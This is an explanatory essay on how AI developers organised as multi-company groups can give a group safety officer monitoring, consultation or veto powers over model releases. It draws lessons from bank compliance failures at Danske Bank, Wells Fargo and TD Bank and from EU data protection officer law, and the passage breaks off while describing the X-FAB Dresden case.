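# Group-level safety officers in AI companies with many legal entities: monitoring, consultation and veto

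## Why an AI developer with many companies needs oversight at group level

A group safety officer oversees safety compliance in all the companies of a corporate group, whatever the officer's title. Some groups give this work to a committee instead. Such roles existed in banking, data protection, medicines and industrial safety before they did in AI. One reason for an AI developer to have a group safety officer is that a business known by a single name is usually a set of legally separate companies, several of which may be able to offer the same model to the public.

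### Parents and subsidiaries

A company is a legal person separate from its owners, so it owns property, signs contracts, owes debts and faces lawsuits in its own name. Lawyers call this separate legal personality. A company that controls another, usually by holding more than half of the votes, is the parent, and the company it controls is the subsidiary. A parent and its subsidiaries together form a group. The term "affiliate" covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, which are companies under the same parent. Each subsidiary has its own directors and legal duties, even if its staff share an office and a boss with the rest of the group.

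The 100 largest US public companies by revenue listed an average of 204 major subsidiaries each for 2020, according to *The New Corporate Law of Corporate Groups* (Pargendler 2024). The median was 116, and only six companies listed fewer than five. These counts are probably low, since there is evidence that firms leave out subsidiaries in tax havens to protect their reputation.

Hardly anyone runs a firm with 204 companies as 204 separate businesses. In *Legal Models and Business Realities of Enterprise Groups*, Strasser and Blumberg (2009) described the typical large firm as a single integrated enterprise under its parent's control, and complained that the law mostly deals with its subsidiaries one at a time.

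Groups have many companies partly because tax rates and rules differ between countries, and a group can choose which company holds a licence or books a sale. They also do it to limit liability. A parent does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts, although courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make it pay. *Managing risk in corporate groups* (Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi, 2023) argues that where courts seldom do so, groups can isolate their risks better by turning more of their units into separate companies. This matters for safety because a group may have the most reason to keep its riskiest activity legally separate from the parent.

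Local law and acquisitions also add companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes one company answerable under California's AI law and an Irish company answerable in the EU. In the *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), SpaceX agreed to combine with the holding company of the AI developer xAI, and the deal used another company, a Nevada subsidiary named K2 Merger Sub.

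Joint ventures, which a company sets up with outside partners, have become common among AI developers. In *OpenAI finalises $10 billion joint venture with PE firms to deploy AI*, Fiegerman and Singh reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had raised more than $4 billion for a firm that helps businesses adopt its software. OpenAI was to own the majority and keep control. Within minutes of that news, Anthropic announced a similar company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

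Companies also often set up a separate company for government work. Google Cloud gave its US government business, Google Public Sector, its own board of directors, and said this was consistent with what other technology companies do. Futurum Group's *Google Continues to Strengthen its Vertical and Ecosystem Focus* reports that Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, gave one purpose of the new division as helping to add staff and facilities with the security clearances that Pentagon work requires.

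Pargendler distinguishes two effects of legal separateness. Asset partitioning means that creditors of one company generally cannot collect from another. Regulatory partitioning means that all other rights and duties attached to one company do not extend to other companies. A court or legislature can relax either without changing the other. Safety depends mostly on regulatory partitioning, because a legal duty to test a model or report an incident falls on a particular company, and its sister companies may have no such duty.

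### A developer with five companies

In a hypothetical AI developer, the parent company owns shares, sets policy for the group and has no customers. A US operating company trains the models and sells them. An Irish company supplies customers in the European Union, a third subsidiary sells to government bodies, and a joint venture sells in a country where the group wanted a local partner. The parent owns 51% of the joint venture and the partner owns the rest.

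| Company | What it does | Parent's share | Can it release a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | Owns the others, sets group policy | – | No |
| US operating company | Trains and sells models | 100% | Yes |
| Irish company | Supplies the EU | 100% | Yes |
| Government-sales company | Sells to public bodies | 100% | Yes |
| Joint venture | Sells abroad with a partner | 51% | Yes |

Release means making a model available to users outside the developer. Internal use means use by the group's own staff or systems. It is a separate question which of these companies is legally the model's provider, the company responsible for it under the EU's AI Act. The answer can depend on details such as whose name is on the product.

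### What falls between the companies

In a group like this one, quite possibly nobody sees all the safety information. The US operating company has the test results, the Irish company hears from European users, and the joint venture hears from its partner's customers. Some of what happens in the government-sales company may be visible only to people with a clearance. A fault that shows up once in each of four companies looks like an isolated oddity to each of them, but someone who read all four reports might see a pattern.

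A subsidiary can also lack the information and staff to oversee the AI systems it uses. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines what the Act means for organizations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It points out that compliance guidance tends to assume an organization has an inventory of its AI systems, access to the documentation and specialists to read it. A local subsidiary that uses a system its parent chose and controls may have none of these. The paper is a desk study of law and documents, so it does not show how common the problem is.

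A risk can also go unmanaged when everyone acts in good faith. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) describes two ways this happens inside a single company: no team is responsible for the risk, or two teams each believe the other is. Company boundaries probably make the second mistake easier. The Irish managers might assume that the Americans had tested for misuse in Polish and Greek, while the Americans assumed that the Europeans were responsible for those tests. Schuett thought it plausible that such gaps contributed to some recorded AI incidents, but acknowledged that there was no public data to show it.

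Another problem arises when one company in the group withholds a model and another releases it. Suppose managers at the US operating company decide against releasing a new model because it gives too much help to people who want to break into computer networks. Their decision binds only that company. The joint venture has a copy of the same model under a licence the two companies signed the year before, and its managers have a launch date and are less worried by the same test results. Unless the licence or a group rule stops them, they can release the model, and people who want help with break-ins can get it from the joint venture.

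The size of this gap depends a good deal on engineering. If the joint venture reaches the model only through servers that the US operating company runs, the US company can refuse to switch the model on. If the joint venture has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can run the model without the US company. Government customers with closed networks may want a copy on their own machines, which would put the government-sales company in much the same position.

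Each board also answers only for its own company, because directors generally owe their duties to the company on whose board they sit. The Irish directors have no duty to ask what the joint venture is doing, and no right to be told. On a strict view of corporate separateness, even the parent's shareholders could not sue a subsidiary's directors or inspect its books, because they hold no shares in the subsidiary, according to a 2023 Oxford Law Blogs summary of Pargendler's research.

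Company law has been moving away from that strict view. Pargendler finds that courts and legislatures in places as different as Delaware, India, France, Japan and Brazil increasingly let a parent's shareholders sue, inspect records or vote on major asset sales at the subsidiary level. These rights are of limited use for safety because they belong to investors, and the rights to inspect and sue mostly help after the event. The law also disregards the separation between parent and subsidiary more readily than the separation between sister companies, so the Irish board still has no power over the joint venture's release.

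The parent needs someone whose job is to monitor safety across all five companies. Oversight belongs at group level because the parent already has the power to act on what it finds. It can replace the directors of a company it owns outright, and its chief executive can call the company directly. But the chief executive has to learn of a problem before acting on it, and is also the person investors hold to the sales forecast. In the joint venture, the partner also has a say and may have different priorities.

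### The three lines

Companies use the term "internal control" for the processes that give an organization reasonable confidence that it will meet its objectives. Examples include a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights and a test that a model must pass before release.

The three lines model assigns roles in managing risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA (2020), a professional body, issued the current version and updated it in September 2024. People in the first line deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. People in the second line help the first line manage those risks, and monitor and challenge its work. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of everyone else independently of management and is accountable to the board. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) identifies the three lines in an AI developer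 as the department that develops and operates the system, the risk management department and the internal auditors.

A group safety officer belongs in the second line of the IIA's Three Lines Model. The officer does not train or sell models, and the managers who do remain responsible for the risks. The officer is also not an auditor, who has to stay out of management's decisions in order to judge them afterwards. The drawback is that, according to the IIA, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. The model does allow a chief risk or compliance officer to report directly to the board, and the law requires this in some regulated industries, especially banking.

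A power to block fits the second line less well than a duty to advise. Schuett counts a legal and compliance team as second line if it has no decision power and only supports those who do. Once the team is responsible for ensuring compliance, it can be part of the first line. By that test, an officer who can stop a release does some of the first line's work. The IIA is less strict, because it treats the "lines" as roles and one person may hold a mixture of them. There is still a tension, because an officer who shares in release decisions will later have to monitor their results.

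The model also provides little guidance on groups. Its diagram has one governing body at the top, whereas the hypothetical developer has five boards. The IIA's definition of an organization is broad enough to include a whole group, but someone still has to decide whether the Irish company's own compliance staff answer to the Irish board, the group officer or both.

It is hard to know how well any of this works. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of the responding internal auditors said that their organization followed the model, but he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The closest was a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That survey covers only internal audit, and it measures perceived rather than actual changes in risk. Critics add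 that people in the second line may not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Distance and separate computer systems probably make this worse.

### One release, three kinds of say

Suppose the Irish company wants to release a new model on Monday. In American tests, the model was better than its predecessor at finding ways into computer networks. The Irish managers believe a filter on users' requests will deal with this, but the group safety officer doubts that anyone has tested the filter properly. The officer's rights determine what happens next.

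If the Irish managers only have to inform the officer, they can send an email on Friday and release the model on Monday. The officer can reply, complain or call the parent's chief executive, but the managers don't have to wait.

With a consultation right, the Irish managers must send the officer the test results in time to be read, wait for the officer's view and answer it before they decide. The decision is still theirs. If the officer advises two more weeks of tests, they may agree, or they may explain why they think the filter is good enough and release the model anyway. The officer sees the evidence beforehand and gets a written reason if the managers go ahead against the advice, which may be awkward for the managers if the filter fails.

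A veto is a right to stop a decision that others have taken or want to take. Here, if the officer refuses, the model stays where it is, however good the Irish managers think their reasons are. If the release needs the officer's approval, an officer who is ill or overworked also delays it, whereas if the officer only has a power to object, the release goes ahead unless somebody acts.

An override is a higher body's decision to proceed despite a veto or negative advice. For example, the parent's board might hear the officer and the Irish managers, then let the release go ahead on Monday after all. If the officer has only a right to be consulted, the Irish managers can reject the advice without overriding anyone, because the choice is theirs. But if group rules send all negative advice to the parent's chief executive and she tells the Irish company to proceed, she has overridden the officer,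 and the decision to release is partly hers.

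## How a group officer monitors subsidiaries and stays independent of them

An officer can object to a planned release only if they know about it. In the Irish example, the officer had heard about the launch, the American test results and the filter. In a group of five companies, such news probably won't arrive unprompted, so the officer needs a routine for collecting the same information from every company, including from managers who would rather withhold it.

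### The monitoring cycle

The work can run as a six-step cycle that restarts whenever a company gets a new model or finds a new use for an old one.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Each company's list of its models, their uses and any copies of weights | One group register with a responsible person for every entry |
| Common standards | The group's safety policy and local law | Specific controls that each company must have |
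| Reports and incident notices | Test results, complaints, faults | A comparable picture of each company, and early warning |
| The officer's own tests | Access to systems, documents and staff | Findings that don't rest on the company's own account |
| Escalation | Serious findings that a company disputes or ignores | A decision by the parent's board |
| Follow-up | Decisions, deadlines, names | Proof that the fault is gone, or a new escalation |

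For the joint venture, an inventory entry would give the model and version, the customers' main uses, the manager responsible, and whether the venture holds the weights or accesses the model through American servers. Okoro and Radeljić add that an organization should establish who controls each system and who holds the evidence about it. They also note that a company may take on a provider's legal duties by substantially modifying another company's system, so an entry can go out of date even if nobody has installed a new system.

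Inventories of AI systems fail by leaving systems out, and an officer can't spot a missing system by reading the list. It helps to compare the list with records kept for other reasons. If a joint venture pays for far more computing than its listed systems would need, the officer can ask why.

Common standards often begin with a safety framework, a developer's own policy for keeping severe risks from its most advanced models at an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. It suggests that a reviewer can translate a framework into a list of controls and check whether each exists, or into a list of processes and judge how mature each one is. "We test for misuse before release" might become a rule that testers run the group's computer-security tests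 in every language in which the company sells, and that a named person signs the results. Vague wording lets all five companies report that they comply while doing quite different things, but if the wording is too rigid, a company with unusual customers or local laws may make its own exceptions without mentioning them.

Each company then reports on its controls at fixed intervals and in the same format, so that the officer can compare the reports. Incidents need a separate notice within hours or days. Managers write both the reports and the notices about their own work, which is a weakness. If a rule requires notice of any "serious" incident, the managers decide what is serious, and they may take a week to do it. A trigger that anyone can observe, such as a user getting past the filter, leaves less room for argument. But an officer who requires notice of every incident will receive hundreds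 of notices and may miss the important one.

The officer checks all this with their own tests. Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might use into four kinds, and their sorting works for a group officer too, although they write about outside reviewers. The officer would learn from structural information, such as policies and organization charts, that the Irish company has a testing policy. Procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation, would give the steps that the policy requires. Operational sources, including staff interviews, can show whether people follow those steps. Technical access to code and monitoring systems might show that somebody switched the filter off in March.

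Staff may censor themselves in front of reviewers, although they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Broad access is also a security risk, because anyone who steals the officer's account can get into all five companies. Homewood and colleagues suggest logging which files reviewers open and limiting each person's access to what their role requires. In the government-sales company, the officer may need a deputy with a security clearance.

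When a company disputes a serious finding or leaves it unresolved, the officer takes it to the parent's board, along with the evidence, the company's answer and the decision the officer wants. Findings tend to get milder if each manager edits them before passing them up, so the officer can write directly to the board and copy in the Irish chief executive, who may add a reply but can't remove anything. Most disputes should end before they reach the board, because it will lose patience with an officer who escalates every one.

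Follow-up needs a person responsible, a deadline and a test that would show the fault is gone. It often fails when a company closes a finding by writing a new procedure, which is quicker than fixing the problem. Homewood and colleagues discuss delaying certain actions until the developer complies in key areas. For example, the Irish company might have to finish the filter test before it could release anything else.

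### Danske Bank in Estonia

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest financial institution, carried out some version of most of these steps and still misjudged its Estonian business for about seven years. The fullest account is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which the bank commissioned from the law firm Bruun & Hjejle. The firm also advised Danske on other matters, so it did not present the investigation as impartial or fully independent.

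Danske bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007 and acquired an Estonian subsidiary with it. A year later it turned the subsidiary into a branch, which is part of the same legal person, so no company boundary impeded oversight for most of the period from 2007 to 2015. In those years the branch served some 10,000 customers from outside Estonia, many from Russia and other former Soviet states, and about €200 billion flowed through their accounts. The investigators could not say how much of this was suspicious, but they expected a large part was. By September 2018 they had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who showed the most warning signs, and considered the vast majority suspicious.

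The branch had its own computer platform. The group's systems for monitoring customers and payments did not cover it, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian. Danske planned to move its Baltic businesses onto the group's platform but dropped the plan in August 2008 because of the cost and work involved.

Even so, warnings reached Copenhagen early. In June 2007 the Russian central bank wrote to the Danish financial supervisor about doubtful transactions by the Estonian bank's customers, which it put at "billions of rubles monthly", and the supervisor forwarded the letter to Danske's executive board. That same summer, Estonian inspectors criticized the bank's checks on foreign customers. On August 27 the group's legal and compliance departments assured the Danish supervisor that the inspectors had found that the bank complied with the law. The Estonian bank did not send the compliance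 department an English summary of the inspection report until September 20.

Much of the later reassurance came from the branch itself, although the group seemed to have several sources. The Danish supervisor, the Danish FSA, has recounted that Danske's heads of legal and compliance replied to its questions in 2012 that they were well aware of the risks and that the branch's procedures took account of them. Bruun & Hjejle found that the two departments had relied on information from the branch for their answer. In 2013 the branch reassured the group with the minutes of a meeting with the Estonian supervisor, but those minutes were based on information the branch had supplied.

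Some of the figures could also be read in two ways. In March 2010 the executive board discussed why the branch filed 30% of the suspicious activity reports in its market. Somebody said that Danske had higher standards than other Estonian banks. That was possible, but a bank with unusually suspicious customers would also file a large share of the reports.

The group's own checks did little better. Compliance staff visited the branch on May 7, 2012 and noticed that it did not screen incoming payments. They wrote that this "might be one of the focus areas going forward", and made similar remarks in their reports for 2013. In November 2012 internal auditors gave the branch's money-laundering controls the best of four ratings and recommended no improvements. Danish law required the bank to have an officer for money-laundering matters. That officer retired at the end of 2012, and the bank did not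 appoint a successor until November 7, 2013. The branch's reporting line to the group also grew from three stages in 2007 to five in April 2014.

A whistleblower in the branch finally got the bank's attention in late 2013, and new audits in early 2014 supported the allegations. The follow-up also failed, as the bank never properly investigated the allegations and concentrated on improving procedures while the customers kept moving money. Within months, managers again told the executive board and the board of directors that things were under control. The last accounts closed in early 2016.

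Danske Bank later said that the branch had "operated too independently of the rest of the Group". The separate platform explains why nobody in Copenhagen could watch the payments, but not why compliance staff who knew about the unscreened payments put off dealing with them. If a joint venture ran its own copy of a model and kept its own logs, a group safety officer could see about as little as Danske's compliance department could, so the officer would need to insist on direct access before the venture opened.

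### Whom local compliance staff answer to

The officer relies on compliance staff in each subsidiary for information. What they pass on depends partly on their reporting line, which determines who instructs, assesses, pays and can dismiss them. Suppose the compliance manager of an Irish subsidiary answers to its chief executive. She hears about plans early and knows the people involved. But the chief executive sets her bonus, so his mistakes are the most awkward thing for her to report to the group.

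If the safety officer at a Dublin subsidiary reports to the group safety officer instead of to local management, she can send bad news without asking anyone in Dublin. But her colleagues may start to see her as head office's informant and stop inviting her to meetings. The Irish directors also have their own legal duties, and they need someone to tell them whether their company is meeting those duties.

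Many companies compromise by giving a manager two reporting lines. The solid line leads to the person who decides her pay and assessment, and the dotted line leads to someone who receives information and may give guidance. She knows which of the two can dismiss her, so the arrangement is less balanced than it looks on an organization chart. The two bosses can also give her contradictory instructions. As Wells Fargo found, who holds the solid line matters more than whether there is a dotted one.

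Employees at the Community Bank, the retail division of the American bank Wells Fargo, were pressed so hard to sell that some opened accounts without the customer's permission. Wells Fargo had a long tradition of leaving the heads of its businesses alone, under the motto "run it like you own it". Its *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes the findings of four independent directors, who investigated with the help of an outside law firm that held 100 interviews.

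The division's risk officer reported directly to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a dotted reporting line to the bank's central risk department. The bank's chief risk officer could not order the division to change anything, and he depended on its risk officer for much of what he knew. In September 2012 he asked the division to explain its sales goals to the bank's risk management committee, and got a presentation with a lot of jargon and few figures. He then spoke at a meeting of regional managers, after which Tolstedt phoned the regional head who had raised the issue with him and told her to stop talking to him.

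In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many employees the whole division had dismissed over improper sales. It received a presentation that mentioned 230 dismissals and left out the total, which was 1,327 for 2014 alone. The directors learned only in September 2016, from settlements with the authorities, that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for such violations since January 2011. They concluded that Tolstedt and her risk officer had kept the figures from them.

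The bank moved 4,100 risk employees from the businesses to the central risk organization in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. The directors wrote that they should have centralized earlier. Doing so would probably have given the center better information, since a risk officer who answered to it would have had less reason to protect Tolstedt. But the investigation also found plenty of poor judgement at the center. The chief operational risk officer, who sat outside the division, knew of roughly 1,000 dismissals a year and thought this was low for a business of that size. The personnel department had a lot of relevant data but never put it together. Shared Assessments, an organization for risk managers, notes that internal auditors rated the division's risk culture "strong" in both 2013 and 2014.

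Making the dotted reporting line more senior also achieved little. In the fall of 2013, the bank moved the division risk officer's dotted line from the chief operational risk officer to the chief risk officer, who found the division's officer somewhat more open afterwards, but never open enough.

### Appointment, pay, staff and budget

Even with the loyalty of local staff, a group safety officer still reports to someone at the parent, often the person most eager to release the model. The usual protection is to have the parent's board appoint the officer and to require its consent for a dismissal. A stronger protection is to ban dismissing the officer for doing the job, as the EU does for data protection officers. Neither helps much against slower ways of sidelining the officer, such as leaving them out of meetings or giving the interesting work to somebody else.

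Pay can compromise an officer's independence even when the appointment is protected. An officer whose bonus is tied to revenue loses money by delaying a launch, and an officer at an AI developer who holds a large block of shares may too. A board committee can set the officer's pay and leave sales out of the formula, but it can hardly stop the share price from rising on news of a release.

Boards can also take pay away after a failure. Wells Fargo's board cancelled the 2016 bonuses and cut the share awards of eight senior executives, including the heads of risk, law, personnel and audit, for a total of about $32 million. Such penalties give officers a reason to speak up early, but also give an officer who has already missed a problem a reason not to look for it.

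The officer needs staff who can run tests without borrowing engineers from the company under review. A committee of directors, such as OpenAI's safety committee, needs such staff even more, because its members meet only occasionally. Whoever does the work should also be able to reach the board directly, preferably without executives present. At Danske in 2013, the head of compliance answered to the head of legal, who answered to the chief financial officer. A warning about Estonia would have had to pass through two people with other priorities before it reached the executive board.

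Budget is easy to overlook because an officer without money keeps the title and all the formal rights. It also raises a problem that more central control does not necessarily solve, since the center already had control in the TD Bank case. The Danish and Wells Fargo cases tend to hide this problem because they make it seem that more central control is always better.

### TD Bank and central control of the budget

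TD Bank Group is a Canadian bank with a large American subsidiary. On October 10, 2024, it settled with US authorities over failures to guard against money laundering, for a total of $3.1 billion according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice described the organization behind the failures in *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024). This is the prosecutors' account, and it was not tested at trial because the bank settled.

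A global anti-money-laundering unit set policy, budgets and staffing for the whole group. The American subsidiary had its own compliance officer, as US law requires. That officer formally set the US budget, but in practice needed the unit chief's approval for the annual budget and for every hire. The technology team also reported directly to the chief, so the American officer believed that someone else was responsible for problems with the monitoring software.

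Senior executives expected every department to keep its spending flat from year to year, which the bank called the "flat cost paradigm". The global unit spent less on the American program in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while the subsidiary's profits rose by about 26%. From January 2018 to April 2024 the bank's automated system failed to monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. The unmonitored transactions totaled more than $18.3 trillion, though many carried little risk. Three money-laundering networks moved over $670 million through the bank, and five employees in its branches helped one of them.

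Employees in the United States had seen the gaps and proposed fixes. After a risk assessment in 2012, they suggested monitoring electronic transfers between American banks, but an executive in the global unit rejected the idea. In 2015 a US regulator told the bank to watch high-risk customers more closely. Executives in the global unit paused the work to do so in October 2016 for lack of resources, and the unit's future chief stopped it again in 2017, partly because of cost. The bank never finished it, although its American compliance managers told the regulator three years in a row that it was under way.

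The American compliance officer shared responsibility with head office for the low spending on compliance. The officer took part in a meeting in August 2019 that postponed several monitoring projects to save money, and boasted in self-assessments of keeping within the flat budget. JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN* quotes a finding by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, that the officer and other compliance managers "failed to seek" sufficient resources. The global chief was under pressure too. In 2019 he wrote to the executive responsible for his budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the American budget stayed roughly flat. This evidence doesn't show whether an American officer with full control of the budget would have spent more.

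The TD case is evidence that central control isn't always stronger. TD's global chief had more power over the subsidiary's compliance work than Wells Fargo's chief risk officer ever had over the Community Bank. Consultants reported weaknesses to the global unit's leaders, and the boards heard about internal auditors' findings. But the global unit used its power to say no to local staff in order to save money. A group officer can be independent of every subsidiary and still depend entirely on the group's finance department.

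One way to limit this danger is to let the group safety officer raise a subsidiary's safety spending above what its managers offer, but not reduce it. Local compliance staff could also take a refused budget request to their own board and the parent's. The OCC (2024), which supervises national banks in the United States, took a similar step after compliance failures at TD's American bank. Besides fining TD $450 million and restricting the American bank's growth, it imposed a measure to ensure that the bank spent enough on repairing its compliance program.

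### Do banks with stronger risk officers take smaller losses?

Investigators wrote about these three banks because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases can't show how often similar arrangements work. Comparing many groups helps with that question. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) compared American bank holding companies, which are parent companies that own one or more banks, and looked at risk officers responsible for the whole group.

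The study's risk management index combines six items. Four cover whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent member of the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average. The items are combined into a single score by principal component analysis, a statistical technique that chooses the weights that capture as much as possible of the variation among banks. The researchers therefore did not have to decide which item matters most.

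The data were collected by hand from company filings for 1994 to 2009. They cover the 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest, which held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. Chief risk officers with real standing were rare. Companies had some kind of chief risk officer in about 81% of the yearly observations, but that officer was among the five best paid in only about 21%.

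The main outcome was tail risk, the size of rare but heavy losses, measured as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average company, this was 4.7%. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a fairly typical difference between companies, went with tail risk 5.4% lower in the following year. When each company was compared with itself over time, the figure was 13.2%. For the average company, these reductions would shrink the average fall on those days from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. The effect is modest, though it could matter a good deal in a crisis. Companies that scored higher before 2007 also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

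It is harder to say whether the risk officers caused any of this. A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous investments and give its risk officer a high rank, so the officer could be a sign of caution and not its source. Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for a culture that never changes, but not for a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare and changes its investments and its risk officer's rank at once.

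To get around this, the researchers predicted each bank's score from the increase in the scores of other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. Those increases should have no direct effect on the bank's own later losses. The predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk, so the researchers concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain all of the link, though they still thought it very difficult to separate the two explanations. Banks of similar size may also share regulators and lines of business, so the method may not fully isolate the score's effect.

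Their findings also suggest that culture matters. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the years afterwards, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. The researchers took this as evidence that a fairly rigid business model shapes both how much risk a bank takes and how much say it gives its risk officer.

The study also gives little guidance on which feature to copy. When separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight replaced the index, neither had a statistically significant link to tail risk in comparisons of the same bank over time. The officer's pay was an estimate for most observations, because companies disclose pay only for their top five executives. The index doesn't measure reporting lines, budgets or the right to block a decision. Falls in share prices are also a rough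 measure of safety, even for a bank. A bank could launder money for years, as Danske's branch probably did, without any effect on its share price until the news came out.

Ellul wrote in a later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), that a strong risk function can restrain tail risk if it is compatible with the right business model and culture. That condition is consistent with what happened at TD Bank, where the compliance chief had authority over the whole group and used it to keep costs flat.

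## Consultation: advice that must be sought and answered

A right to be consulted gives a group safety officer a say in a planned release, not just knowledge of it, but leaves the decision with the managers. The fullest legal model is the data protection officer (DPO) under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

The GDPR governs the use of personal data and puts most duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer (DPO), and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its report *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) cites 2023 research that found more than 700,000 organizations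 with a registered DPO, so organizations have a good deal of experience with the role.

### What a consultation right consists of

Some event has to trigger the consultation. Article 38(1) of the GDPR sets a very broad trigger by requiring the controller to involve the DPO, "properly and in a timely manner", in all issues relating to personal data. Article 35(2) is narrower. A controller planning a high-risk use of data must write an impact assessment and seek the DPO's advice when doing so. The broad rule covers more, but managers have to notice that they have an "issue". An AI developer could list events that are hard to overlook, such as a new model, a new country, a weakened filter or a customer who wants a copy of the weights.

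The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions under a parallel regulation. In *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025), it suggests adding a consultation checkpoint to the forms for planning or approving a project. The form is then incomplete if the project manager forgets to consult the officer.

The officer also needs to see the evidence. Article 38(2) gives DPOs access to personal data and to the operations that use it. For generative AI, the EDPS expects them to understand the system's whole lifecycle, including how its inputs and outputs work. A safety officer would need the full test results, including failed runs, because a summary lets the people who want the release choose what to show. At Wells Fargo, such a summary left out the total number of dismissals.

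The GDPR sets no deadline for the DPO's advice, but it does set one for the data protection authority's. If an impact assessment shows a high risk that the controller can't reduce, the controller must consult the authority before starting. The law firm Matheson notes in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* that this can take up to eight weeks, plus another six for complex cases. A group could give its safety officer ten working days, starting when the officer has the complete file. If the period started with the first email, managers could use it up by sending the documents one at a time. The rule should also cover what happens if the officer doesn't reply. If the release has to wait indefinitely, the officer can block it by doing nothing, which goes beyond a right to be consulted.

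A deadline helps little if the officer has no time to read. Many DPOs also have another job. The EDPS calculates that a DPO who spends 10% of the working year on the role has about 20 days for it, and that two annual network meetings may take eight of those days.

The advice should be the officer's own. In the EU institutions, nobody may require a DPO to get advice approved before giving it. The advice should also be specific enough that managers have to accept or reject it, such as "Do not release until testers have tried the filter in Polish and Greek." If the officer says only that "there are some concerns about the filter", managers can agree and release the model anyway.

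That answer should come from somebody with the power to delay the release, because a project manager without that power can only explain why the launch date won't change. Under the GDPR the controller is responsible for the decision, so a DPO who serves five companies may get five different answers to the same advice. The EDPS wants DPOs to be able to give a dissenting opinion to whoever makes the final decision and, where appropriate, to inform the EDPS itself.

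The GDPR does not expressly require a controller to give reasons for rejecting the advice. In 2017 guidelines that the EDPB later endorsed, the authorities recommended recording the reasons for any such disagreement as good practice. They were firmer on impact assessments, saying that the document should specifically justify in writing why the controller did not take the advice into account.

The standard form for these assessments may not make this easy. The EDPB's draft *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has one heading for the DPO's advice and another for the conclusion and decision. CEDPO (2026), which represents DPO associations, asked for an additional field requiring the controller to record any decision to reject the advice, and why. It also wanted the form to show whether the DPO had reservations and how the controller resolved them. Without such a field, a reader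 could find a warning under one heading and an approval under the next, with no explanation of why the organization went ahead.

### One officer for several companies

Article 37(2) lets a group of companies appoint a single DPO if every establishment can easily reach that person. The 2017 guidelines add that the DPO, with a team if necessary, must be able to communicate in the languages of the authorities and the people concerned. In more than a third of the answers to an EDPB survey, the DPO served a group of companies or several public bodies.

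The EDPS is more cautious and wants shared DPOs to remain exceptional in the EU institutions. One reason is that a shared DPO might have to advise on a transfer of data between two institutions that they serve. The EDPS suggests that a deputy, or the DPO of another institution, assess the transfer instead. The example group has the same difficulty when the US operating company licenses a model to the joint venture. An officer who told the US company that it was safe to hand over the weights may be reluctant to tell the joint venture a month later that the model is too dangerous to release. A deputy could advise one of the two entities.

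Article 38(3) protects the DPO's independence. The organization may not instruct the DPO on how to do the job, such as what conclusion to reach or whether to contact the authority. It may not dismiss or penalize the DPO for doing the job, and the DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. Even a delayed promotion can count as a penalty, and threatening a penalty is also prohibited. DPOs in the EU institutions have stronger protection because they serve terms of three to five years and the institution needs the EDPS's consent to dismiss them. The EDPS does not accept a reorganization or the abolition of the post as grounds for dismissal. In February 2026, it announced rules for obtaining its consent.

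None of this gives the DPO the power to decide. Article 39 lists the DPO's tasks as informing, advising, monitoring and dealing with the supervisory authority. The EDPS goes further and argues that an institution cannot make its DPO responsible for compliance, because that would give the DPO authority over how the institution uses data and so create a conflict of interest.

### X-FAB Dresden

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on such conflicts in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). X-FAB, a German company, employed a man the judgment calls FC. From June 2015 he was DPO for X-FAB, its parent and the parent's other German subsidiaries. Each company appointed him separately, to give them all the same level of data protection. He also chaired X-FAB's works council, which represents the employees, and was vice-chair of a central works council for three companies in the group.

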